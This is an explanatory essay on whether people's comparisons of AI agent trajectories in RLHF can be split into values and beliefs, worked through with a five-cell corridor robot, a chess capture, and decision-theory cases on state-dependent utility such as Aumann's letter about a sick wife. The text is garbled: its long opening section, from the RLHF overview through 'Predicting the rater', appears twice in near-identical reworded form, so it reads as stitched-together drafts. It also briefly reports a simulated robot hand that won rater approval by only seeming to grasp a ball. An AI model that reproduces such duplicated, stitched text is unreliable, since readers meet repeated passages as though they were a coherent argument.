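# Can human judgments of agent behaviour be separated into values and beliefs?

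## What a comparison of two trajectories records

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do. A person, the rater, looks at two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. A program fits a numerical score to many such answers, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. The method suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a formula for it. A rater's answer depends on what the rater wants, but also on what the rater thinks happened and what they think will come of it, and those beliefs may be wrong. This raises the question of whether anyone can work out from the answers what raters want without including their mistakes.

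*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method work with modern neural networks. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and usually took three to five seconds to choose between them. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models, and most tuning on preferences still uses the same statistical rule. The behaviour being compared has become more complicated, though. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is a benchmark built from pairs of whole trajectories in which AI agents talk with a user and call software tools.

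### A robot in a corridor

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a small case. Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a treasure in cell 5 and a robot somewhere in the others. (It is a cut-down version of a grid in Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*.)

The *state* $s$ is the cell the robot is in. The *action* $a$ is a move left or right. The *transition dynamics* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. Here a move right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3, so $P(3 \mid 2, \text{right}) = 1$; if the wheels slipped one time in ten, it would be 0.9. Cell 1 has a wall on its left, so a robot that moves left there stays where it is. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$, such as "always move right", gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A *trajectory*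 is a sequence of states and actions, and a *segment* is a finite piece of one, such as (2, right, 3).

The *reward function* $r$ gives the immediate worth of each state, or of each state and action together. It stands for the rater's values, meaning what the rater cares about. Say that the treasure is worth 8, that every other cell is worth 0, and that the episode ends at the treasure. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

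$$G = r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2) + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. This example uses $\gamma = 0.5$, a steep discount that keeps the arithmetic easy. A robot that walks right from cell 2 reaches the treasure three steps later, so its return is $0.5^3 \times 8 = 1$.

The *value function* is the return one should expect from a state, given a policy and some dynamics:

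$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[\, \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s \right]$$

Despite its name, the value function depends on $P$ and $\pi$ as well as on someone's values. Suppose a rater, Ann, cares only about the treasure and expects the robot to take the shortest route. She thinks that the corridor wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left comes out in cell 5. She therefore believes that cell 1 is next to the treasure.

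| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the real corridor, always moving right | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Value as Ann sees it | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The reward function is the same in both rows. The difference comes entirely from Ann's *world model*, which consists of her beliefs about the dynamics, what the robot will do next, and what the trajectory she watched contained.

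### From choices to scores

Ann now sees two segments that start in cell 2. In A the robot steps left to cell 1, and in B it steps right to cell 3. If Ann scores a segment by adding the rewards inside it to the value she assigns to the cell where it stops, A gets 4 and B gets 2, because neither segment contains any reward before its last cell. Researchers disagree about what raters actually score, and there are rival formulas.

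People are not perfectly consistent, so the standard model turns scores into probabilities. Under the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater picks A over B is

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma(S_A - S_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_A - S_B)}}$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two scores. For Ann this is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. She picks the step to the left 88 times in 100. Equal scores would give one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also assumed that raters answer at random a tenth of the time, which would bring Ann's figure down to 84.

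A developer sees the choices and has to infer the scores from them. Usually, the developer starts with a neural network that assigns a reward to each step, adds up the rewards over each segment, and computes the probability $\hat p$ that the network gives to the choice the rater made. The penalty for that choice is $-\ln \hat p$. If the network gives A a probability of 0.88, the penalty is 0.13 if Ann picks A and 2.13 if she picks B. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total penalty over all recorded choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model, a standard tool in economics, with trajectory segments as the alternatives. The example here has only one rater, but the survey warns that pooling many raters yields a score that partly reflects how the developer sampled and combined them.

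With enough repetitions, the developer learns each choice probability exactly and can calculate the gap in scores from it, using $S_A - S_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For example, a probability of 0.88 corresponds to a gap of about 2. Because the logistic curve always rises, each probability corresponds to exactly one gap once the scale is known; *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives the short proof.

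The developer may still not know what accounts for the gap between the two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the fitted score represents whatever aspects the rater was using, and that using the model doesn't imply that human values are literally a single number.

### One table of choices, two raters

A second rater, Ben, knows about the wall and expects the robot to keep moving right. He also likes seeing the robot in cell 1, and values each moment it spends there at 3.5. His score for A is 4, the sum of that 3.5 and the 0.5 that cell 1 is worth as a starting point for the treasure. His score for B is 2. Ben picks A 88 times in 100, as Ann does.

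A rater is a pair $(r, m)$, where $r$ is the reward function and $m$ is the world model. Each pair produces a table of choice probabilities, one for every comparison the developer might ask for. The general question is whether only one pair could have produced a given table.

This is a question about *identification*. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one answer, up to harmless changes such as rescaling. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls a model unidentifiable if two different settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour. A developer who only ever asks about A and B therefore cannot tell Ann from Ben, even with a million answers.

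Whether other comparisons would tell them apart depends on how we assume raters score segments. If raters only add up the rewards inside each segment, their world models don't affect their choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under this assumption, logistic choices among all possible segments determine the reward of every step that can occur. For example, when raters compare a single step with an empty segment, the log-odds of choosing the step equal its reward. The proof relies on unusual comparisons like this one and on raters following the logistic rule exactly.

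The guarantee can fail if the score includes something else. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows this for raters who pay uneven attention and fall back on default answers. If the defaults can be anything, every reward function fits the choice probabilities, and more choices of the same kind do not narrow it down. In an older, related problem from decision theory, a person's choices do not determine a unique set of subjective probabilities.

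### Predicting the rater and serving the rater

Some uses of the data don't require separating values from beliefs. By Skalse and colleagues' test, data suffice for a purpose if any two candidate explanations that predict the same data also agree on everything the purpose requires.

The data are enough to predict further choices of the same kind, because the prediction is the table itself. A company that wants only to forecast which clip its raters will click on can treat Ann and Ben as the same person.

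Suppose instead that the developer wants the robot to act well on the rater's behalf in the real corridor, which has a wall. The robot then needs the policy that earns the most reward under the true dynamics, and this policy differs between the two raters. For Ann, the robot should always go right. For Ben, a robot in cell 1 should keep pushing against the wall, because earning 3.5 at each step gives a total of $3.5/(1 - 0.5) = 7$, while leaving for the treasure would give only 4. A robot in cell 2 should go left to reach cell 1. If the developer mistakes Ann for Ben, the robot will stay at the wall and earn Ann no reward, since she values only the treasure.

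Even predicting raters' choices requires separating values from beliefs once those beliefs change. If both raters are told about the wall, Ben, who already knew, still picks A 88 per cent of the time. Ann's score for A drops to 0.5, and she now picks it only about 18 per cent of the time.

Skalse and colleagues have a theorem about a closely related difficulty. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal chance. A reward of 10 for X and 0 for Y averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for X and 10 for Y. Some kinds of data fix only this average, which does no harm while the odds stay even. But if the agent moves to a place where the action always leads to X, one reward function gives 10 and the other gives 0. They prove that with data of this kind, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. The theorem concerns a change of environment,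 not a mistaken rater, but I think the resemblance is close because a mistaken rater judges behaviour for one world and the agent then acts in another.

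## What a comparison of two trajectories records

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' behaviour. A human rater compares two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. A program fits a numerical score to many such answers, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. A rater's answer depends on what the rater wants, but also on what they think happened and what they think will result, and they may be wrong about both. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can work out what raters want from their answers without including their mistakes.

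Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work with modern neural networks. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and most tuning on preferences still uses the same statistical rule. The behaviour being compared has become more complicated. The benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) consists of pairs of whole trajectories in which AI agents talk with a user and call software tools.

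### A robot in a corridor

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a small case. Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a treasure in cell 5 and a robot in one of the others. (It is a cut-down version of a grid in Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*.)

The *state* $s$ is the cell the robot is in. The *action* $a$ is a move left or right. The *transition dynamics* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. Here a move right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3, so $P(3 \mid 2, \text{right}) = 1$; if the wheels slipped one time in ten, it would be 0.9. A wall is to the left of cell 1, so a robot that moves left from cell 1 stays where it is. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$, such as "always move right", gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A *trajectory*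 is a sequence of states and actions, and a *segment* is a finite piece of one, such as (2, right, 3).

The *reward function* $r$ gives the immediate worth of each state, or of each state and action together. It stands for the rater's values, meaning what the rater cares about. Say that the treasure is worth 8, that every other cell is worth 0, and that the episode ends at the treasure. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

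$$G = r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2) + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, which is steep but keeps the arithmetic easy, a robot that walks right from cell 2 reaches the treasure three steps later and has a return of $0.5^3 \times 8 = 1$.

The *value function* is the return one should expect from a state, given a policy and some dynamics:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[\, \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s \right]$$

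Despite its name, the value function depends on more than a person's values, because its formula also includes $P$ and $\pi$. Suppose a rater, Ann, cares only about the treasure and expects the robot to take the shortest route. She also thinks that the corridor wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left comes out in cell 5, which would put cell 1 next to the treasure.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
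|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the real corridor, always moving right | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Value as Ann sees it | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The reward function is the same in both rows. The difference comes entirely from Ann's *world model*, meaning her beliefs about the dynamics, what the robot will do next, and what the trajectory she watched contained.

### From choices to scores

Ann now compares two segments that start in cell 2. In A the robot steps left to cell 1, and in B it steps right to cell 3. Suppose she scores a segment by adding the rewards inside it to the value she thinks its last cell has. Researchers disagree about what raters score and have proposed other formulas. Neither segment contains any reward before its last cell, so A gets 4 and B gets 2.

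People are not perfectly consistent, so the standard model turns scores into probabilities. Under the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater picks A over B is

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma(S_A - S_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_A - S_B)}}$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two scores. For Ann this is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. She picks the step to the left 88 times in 100. Equal scores would give one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also assumed that raters answer at random a tenth of the time, which would bring Ann's figure down to 84.

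A developer sees the choices and must infer the scores from them. The usual method is to have a neural network assign a reward to each step, sum the rewards over each segment, and use the sums to compute the probability $\hat p$ of the rater's choice. The penalty for that choice is $-\ln \hat p$. If the network gives A a probability of 0.88, the penalty is 0.13 if Ann picks A and 2.13 if she picks B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty over all recorded choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model, with trajectory segments as the alternatives. The survey also warns that pooling many raters yields a score that partly reflects how the developer sampled and combined them, but the problem with beliefs arises even with one rater.

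With enough repetitions, the developer learns each choice probability exactly and can calculate the gap in scores from it, using $S_A - S_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For example, a probability of 0.88 corresponds to a gap of about 2. Because the logistic curve rises everywhere, each probability corresponds to exactly one gap on a given scale. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives a short proof.

The developer doesn't necessarily know what the gap consists of. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the fitted score represents whatever aspects of the behaviour the rater was using, and that the model does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

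### One set of choices, two raters

A second rater, Ben, knows about the wall and expects the robot to keep moving right. He also likes to see the robot in cell 1, and each step it spends there is worth 3.5 to him. His score for A is 3.5 plus the 0.5 that cell 1 is worth as a starting point for the treasure, for a total of 4. His score for B is 2. Ben picks A 88 times in 100, exactly as often as Ann does.

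A rater is a pair $(r, m)$ of a reward function $r$ and a world model $m$. Each pair produces a table with one choice probability for every comparison the developer might ask for. The general question is whether only one pair could have produced a given table.

This is a question about *identification*. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one answer, up to harmless changes such as rescaling. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a model unidentifiable if two different settings of its parameters result in the same behaviour. More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. A developer who only ever asks about A and B could not distinguish Ann from Ben even with a million answers.

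Whether other comparisons would tell them apart depends on how we assume raters score segments. If raters only add up the rewards inside each segment, their world models don't affect their choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in this case, logistic choices among all possible segments determine the reward of every step that can occur. This is because the log-odds of choosing a single step over an empty segment equal that step's reward. The result requires unusual comparisons like this one and raters who follow the logistic rule exactly.

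The guarantee can fail if the score includes anything else. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows this for raters who pay uneven attention and fall back on default answers. If the defaults can be anything, every reward function fits the choice probabilities, and collecting more choices of the same kind does not help. In an older, related problem in decision theory, a person's choices do not determine a unique set of subjective probabilities.

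### Predicting the rater and serving the rater

Some uses of the data don't need an answer. Under a test from Skalse and colleagues, data are enough for a purpose if any two candidates that agree on the data also agree on everything the purpose requires.

The data are enough to predict further choices of the same kind, because the table is itself the prediction. A company that only wants to predict which clip its raters will click on does not need to distinguish Ann from Ben.

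Suppose instead that the purpose is to act well on the rater's behalf in the real corridor, which has a wall. The developer then needs the policy that earns the most reward under the true dynamics, and this policy differs between the two raters. For Ann, the robot should always go right. For Ben, a robot in cell 1 should push against the wall forever, because it collects 3.5 at each step for a discounted total of $3.5/(1 - 0.5) = 7$, while leaving for the treasure would bring only 4. From cell 2, it should go left to cell 1. If the developer mistakes Ann for Ben, the robot will go left from cell 2 and stay at the wall, and Ann will get nothing because she values only the treasure.

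Even predicting raters' choices requires separating their values from their beliefs once those beliefs change. If both raters are told about the wall, Ben, who already knew, still picks A 88 per cent of the time. Ann's score for A drops to 0.5, and she now picks it only about 18 per cent of the time.

Skalse and colleagues also prove a theorem about a closely related problem. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal chance. A reward of 10 for X and 0 for Y averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for X and 10 for Y. Some kinds of data determine only this average, which is enough while the odds stay even. But if the agent moves to an environment where the action always leads to X, one candidate reward gives 10 and the other gives 0. The theorem shows that data of this kind leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. It concerns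 a change of environment rather than a mistaken rater, but the two cases are closely similar because a mistaken rater judges behaviour for one world and the agent then acts in another. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer what travellers want from the routes they take, similarly notes that a learned reward can absorb beliefs when the model leaves out part of the traveller's situation.

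### The captured queen

Chess is a more natural example than the corridor. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a rater who only wants the agent to win, and who often chooses trajectories in which it captures the opponent's queen. Suppose, for illustration, that segment A ends with the queen captured, segment B ends without a capture, and the rater picks A 88 per cent of the time, so the gap in scores is 2. At least three explanations are consistent with this result.

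A person who prefers the chess segment in which the agent takes a queen may simply like captures and give this one 2 points. Or she may care only about winning, give a win 10 points, and believe that the capture raises the chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, which also makes it worth 2 points. Or she may have misread the board. Perhaps she missed that the agent lost its own queen in the exchange. Her 70 per cent estimate would then be for a position that never arose. If she had seen the real position, she might have put the chance of winning at 50 per cent in both segments and had no preference.

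These explanations of the rater's answer call for different moves once the agent has to play. Suppose that taking the queen lets the opponent checkmate two moves later. If the rater likes captures enough, the agent should take the queen. If she wants to win, it should leave the queen alone, and she would be glad it did. If she misread the board, an agent trained on her answer may come to favour queen trades, which she never meant to praise.

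So beliefs enter a comparison in three places. One is the rater's belief about what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which raters approved of a simulated robot hand because it seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Raters can also misjudge text. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes two cases in which a language model merely repeated the user's words back. The response was rated 1 and 47 in one case, and 1 and 91 in the other, most likely because the annotator didn't read it carefully on one occasion.

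A person's choice between two clips can also depend on what they expect to happen next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it crash. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, neither group differed reliably from people who had seen no such video, and the analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. But participants were assigned to the groups at random, so different tastes in driving are unlikely to explain the difference.

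The last kind of belief is about which means serve which ends. A chess player who has learned that material wins games can approve of capturing a queen without forecasting how this particular game will go. In the formulas, this belief ends up in the value function along with the forecast, but in practice it is the belief most easily mistaken for a value, because the rater may hold it as a rule of thumb and never spell out the reason. Christiano and colleagues told their raters, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." That instruction might keep out forecasts, but it can't keep out a rater's sense of what counts as progress. In the racing game Enduro, where the aim is to pass other cars, their raters tended to reward any progress towards passing one. The instructions had told them to favour passing, so some of this may reflect a generous reading of the task. Rewarding progress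 helped the agent do better than one that a standard algorithm had trained on the game's own score, because an agent has to get close to a car to pass it.

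## Why choices alone do not fix probabilities and utilities

The chess rater who cared only about winning gave a win 10 points and thought that capturing the queen raised the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A rater who gives a win 5 points and thinks the capture raises that chance by 40 percentage points would choose the same way just as often. Further questions might separate these two raters, for example by asking them to compare a win with something whose worth the developer already knows. But decision theorists found long ago that some such raters can't be told apart, however many choices one collects. They were studying people who bet on events, which is a simpler setting than trajectories.

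### States, outcomes and acts

Most of this work uses a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. A *state of the world* $s$ specifies everything the person is unsure about and cannot influence, such as whether a patient recovers. (This differs from the corridor, where a state was a robot's position.) An *outcome* $x$ is what the person ends up with, such as 100 dollars. An *act* $f$ assigns an outcome $f(s)$ to every state $s$. For example, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the patient recovers and nothing otherwise is an act.

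The data are the person's preferences between acts, and Savage assumes that she has one for every pair, including pairs that nobody will ever offer her. The expected utility of an act is

$$U(f) = \sum_s p(s)\, u(s, f(s))$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability she gives to state $s$, and $u(s,x)$ is what outcome $x$ is worth to her in that state. If an outcome is worth the same in every state, her utility is *state-independent* and one can write $u(x)$. Otherwise it is *state-dependent*.

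Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, for some probability $p$ and some state-independent utility $u$. *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) calls the sure-thing principle the most famous of these axioms. It requires that if two acts give the same outcomes in some states, the choice between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are. This is why expected utility can be a sum with a separate term for each state. The usual statement of the theorem adds that $p$ is unique, and that $u$ is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

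Bets reveal a person's beliefs if the prize is worth as much to her in one outcome as in another. Suppose she would rather have a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains tomorrow than one that pays 100 dollars if it snows. If 100 dollars are worth the same to her on a rainy day as on a snowy one, she must think rain more likely. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed this way of measuring belief before Savage.

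### The same choices with other probabilities

Drop that assumption and the probabilities are no longer unique. The proof takes two lines. Suppose that $p$ and $u$ describe a person's preferences. Pick any other probabilities $q$ that are positive on the same states as $p$, and define a new utility

$$v(s,x) = \frac{p(s)\,u(s,x)}{q(s)}$$

on those states. The expected utility of an act $f$ under $q$ and $v$ is then

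$$\sum_s q(s)\, v(s,f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(s)\,u(s,f(s))}{q(s)} = \sum_s p(s)\,u(s,f(s)).$$

The $q$'s cancel, so every act keeps the same expected utility and the two pairs rank all acts identically. Noisy choices don't distinguish the pairs either, because under the logistic rule choice probabilities depend only on these expected utilities.

The proof places few restrictions on $q$. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) points out that one could assign the same uniform probabilities to everybody who satisfies Savage's axioms and attribute all the differences between people to their utilities. Choices determine even less when states can have probability zero. If a person does not care what she gets in some state, she may think the state impossible, or she may think it likely and expect that nothing will matter to her there. Her choices are the same in both cases. According to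 Baccelli, we can safely infer only that she gives a positive probability to any state in which she does care what she gets.

There is a slightly more general version in Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*. One can also multiply all the utilities by a common positive number $\beta$ and add a constant $\alpha_s$ in each state:

$$v(s,x) = \alpha_s + \beta\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x).$$

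The constants raise the expected utility of every act by the same amount, $\sum_s q(s)\alpha_s$, so they never affect a choice. They can represent how much the person wants the state itself to come about. For example, someone may want rain for her garden, but her preferences between tickets will not show this.

The choices do fix the products $p(s)u(s,x)$, up to a common unit and those constants. Within any single state that matters to her, these products determine how she ranks the outcomes and how averse she is to risk. Baccelli finds the asymmetry thought-provoking, because choices leave the agent's beliefs almost entirely open and yet reveal nearly everything that decision theorists usually want from a utility function. But her choices do not fix the relative size of utilities across states, which anyone acting on her behalf would need in order to weigh a gain in one state against a loss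 in another.

### A wife's bets

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a man who is completely paralysed by a neurological condition and may or may not recover within a year. His wife privately puts the chance of recovery at 10 per cent. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. Suppose each dollar would be worth three times as much to her in that case.

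An observer who wants to learn her belief offers her a ticket that pays one dollar if her husband recovers. At a price of $c$ dollars, she gains $1-c$ if he recovers and loses $c$ if he does not. She is indifferent when

$$0.1 \times 3 \times (1-c) = 0.9 \times 1 \times c,$$

which gives $c = 0.25$. The observer, who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way, concludes that she puts her husband's chances at 25 per cent.

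More bets would not correct the mistake. The three women below would all make the same bets, because in every row the probability of an outcome times the worth of a dollar in that outcome is 0.3 for recovery and 0.9 for continued paralysis.

| | Chance of recovery | Worth of a dollar if he recovers | Worth of a dollar if he stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wife | 10% | 3 | 1 |
| The woman the observer imagines | 25% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
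| A woman who would need money for his care | 50% | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Asking the wife for the probability that her husband will recover, and paying her for accuracy, does not help either. Experimenters often use the quadratic scoring rule, which pays a flat sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Tsakas's 2025 paper shows that the rule rewards honesty only if money is worth the same in both states. With the numbers used here, the wife does best by reporting 25 per cent. A low report would cost her most if her husband recovered, which is when she would most want the money, so she reports a higher probability than she believes. Choosing a report means choosing an act from a menu, and the cancellation applies to any menu of acts.

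In another version from the same paper, the wife is indifferent about paying a 10,000-dollar premium for insurance that pays 100,000 dollars if her husband stays paralysed. Under state-independent utility, she must believe he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. A belief of 10 per cent would also fit, but only if a dollar were worth 81 times as much to her after his recovery as it would be if he stayed paralysed. Most people would find that hard to believe. If we assume that this ratio lies between one third and three, her belief must lie between 75 and about 96 per cent. That range is useful, but it depends on a judgment about her circumstances that her choice of insurance does not support.

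As with Ann and Ben, the wrong split does not harm predictions of further choices of the same kind, such as which insurance the wife will buy. Tsakas points out that it could lead to a wrong prediction of whether she will book a holiday for next summer. It can also mislead an adviser who knows more than she does. Suppose the true chance of recovery is 50 per cent and the ticket costs 60 cents. For the wife in the first row, buying brings an expected gain of $0.5 \times 3 \times 0.4 = 0.6$ against an expected loss of $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, so the adviser should buy it for her. For the wife in the second row, the gain is 0.24 and the loss 0.36, so the adviser should not buy it.

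### What the axioms rule out

Savage's theorem delivers a state-independent utility, and two of his axioms bear on the example of the wife because they concern state-independence. P3 says that if a person prefers one outcome to another outright, she must also prefer it when she would receive either one only if a particular event occurs, leaving aside events that make no difference to her choices. P4 says that which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the size or kind of the prize.

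These are substantial demands. Karni and colleagues give the example of somebody who lives where it usually freezes and prefers a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt, but would prefer the shirt if the temperature soared. Her ranking of the two outcomes depends on the state, and an observer could detect this from her choices.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, distinguishes what the postulates exclude from what they allow. In his example, Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and a decision theorist tries to learn his expert opinion by letting him bet on the result. If she lives, $x$ dollars are worth $x$ to him. Baccelli then varies how much $x$ dollars are worth to him if she dies.

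In one variation, Mr. Smith becomes cautious after her death, and $x$ dollars are then worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving the operation. He can bet on her death or on an event that has one chance in ten and occurs only if she lives. For a prize of 100 dollars, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, because $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ while $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$. For a prize of 9 dollars, he prefers to bet on her death, because $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$ while $0.5 \times \sqrt{9} = 1.5$. This switch violates P4, so the decision theorist can see that something is wrong. In another variation, he would turn to a life of prayer after her death and prefer less money to more, which violates P3 just as visibly.

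Now suppose that her death would merely leave him downhearted, so that he enjoyed each dollar half as much. He still prefers more money to less in either case, and his attitude to risk is the same. All of Savage's postulates hold. But in his bets, a dollar has weight $0.5 \times 1$ if she survives and $0.5 \times 0.5$ if she dies, so the decision theorist concludes that he gives her a two in three chance of surviving, when he actually believes it is one in two. If Mrs. Smith is relying on his opinion to decide whether to have the operation, the error could matter a great deal.

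Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed an alternative to Savage's system in 1963. They let outcomes be lotteries with known odds, such as spins of a roulette wheel, which allowed them to work with a finite number of states. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, writes out their state-independence axiom. Take two lotteries, each of which offers the same odds in every state. If a person prefers one of them given some event that she thinks has a positive chance, she must prefer it given any other event too. Together with the rest of their axioms, this makes her utility in each state that matters to her a stretched and shifted copy of a single function:

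$$u(s,x) = a(s)\,u(x) + b(s), \qquad a(s) > 0.$$

The axiom allows the stretching factor $a(s)$ to differ between states. For the paralysed man's wife it is 3 in one state and 1 in the other, and for Mr. Smith the factors are 1 and 1/2. Nau notes that such factors would affect choices in exactly the same way as beliefs, and he calls attributing state-independent utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable".

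So state-independent *preferences* are weaker than state-independent *utility*. They guarantee that some state-independent utility fits the person's choices, but not that this utility is the person's own. Tsakas (2021) makes the same distinction in *Identification of misreported beliefs*. One can use choices between acts to test whether such a utility exists, but needs other data to test whether it is the actual one. (Whether people have an "actual" belief apart from their choices is disputed.) A stricter axiom would not help, because both descriptions of the wife generate the same preferences and therefore meet the same conditions on preferences.

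Tsakas gives a historical explanation for why so many people overlooked this seemingly simple point. The early theorists wanted to predict choices and to give subjective probability a respectable definition, and the state-independent pair was enough for both. When applied economists later wanted to measure what people really believed, they used the same probabilities as if they were those beliefs.

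### Dollars and yen

The problem with bets can arise even when the subject has no personal stake in the event, so love and grief are not its only source. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes a 1990 example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane that involves only exchange rates.

Suppose there are two possible states tomorrow, one in which a dollar buys 100 yen and one in which it buys 200. A trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first state and receiving one in the second. An observer who assumes a dollar has the same value in both states infers that she thinks they are equally likely.

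A second observer pays in yen. A dollar is worth 100 yen in the 100-yen state and 200 yen in the 200-yen state. The trader is therefore indifferent between a ticket that pays 100 yen in the first state and one that pays 200 yen in the second. If a yen has the same value to her in both states, she must think the first state is twice as likely as the second, so her probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

Both observers have watched the same person, and each has found preferences that satisfy all of the axioms. The rescaling formula connects their answers. A yen is worth 1/100 of a dollar in one state and 1/200 in the other. Multiplying these values by the first observer's probability of one half for each state, then dividing by the second observer's probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, gives 0.0075 in both states. A yen therefore has a constant value under the second observer's probabilities.

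Offering the trader both currencies at once would not settle which observer is right. She would prefer 150 yen to a dollar in the first state and a dollar to 150 yen in the second. That violates P3, so no state-independent utility fits her choices over the larger set of outcomes, and the method gives no probabilities. Which currency holds its value for her presumably depends on where she plans to spend the money and what things will cost there, neither of which is part of the bets.

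### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The sick wife story is older than those of Mr. Smith and the paralysed man. It goes back to Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). The economist Jacques Drèze, who had noticed the problem himself in 1961, published the letter as an appendix to his chapter *Decision theory with moral hazard and statedependent preferences* (2009) when the chapter first appeared in a 1987 book.

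As Karni and colleagues recount the letter, Aumann describes a man who loves his wife so much that without her his life is "less 'worth living.'" She falls ill and needs a routine but dangerous operation to survive. The man can bet 100 dollars on her survival or on the toss of a coin. Even if he thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, he may well prefer to bet on her survival, because the coin might pay out after she had died, when the money would be "somehow worthless".

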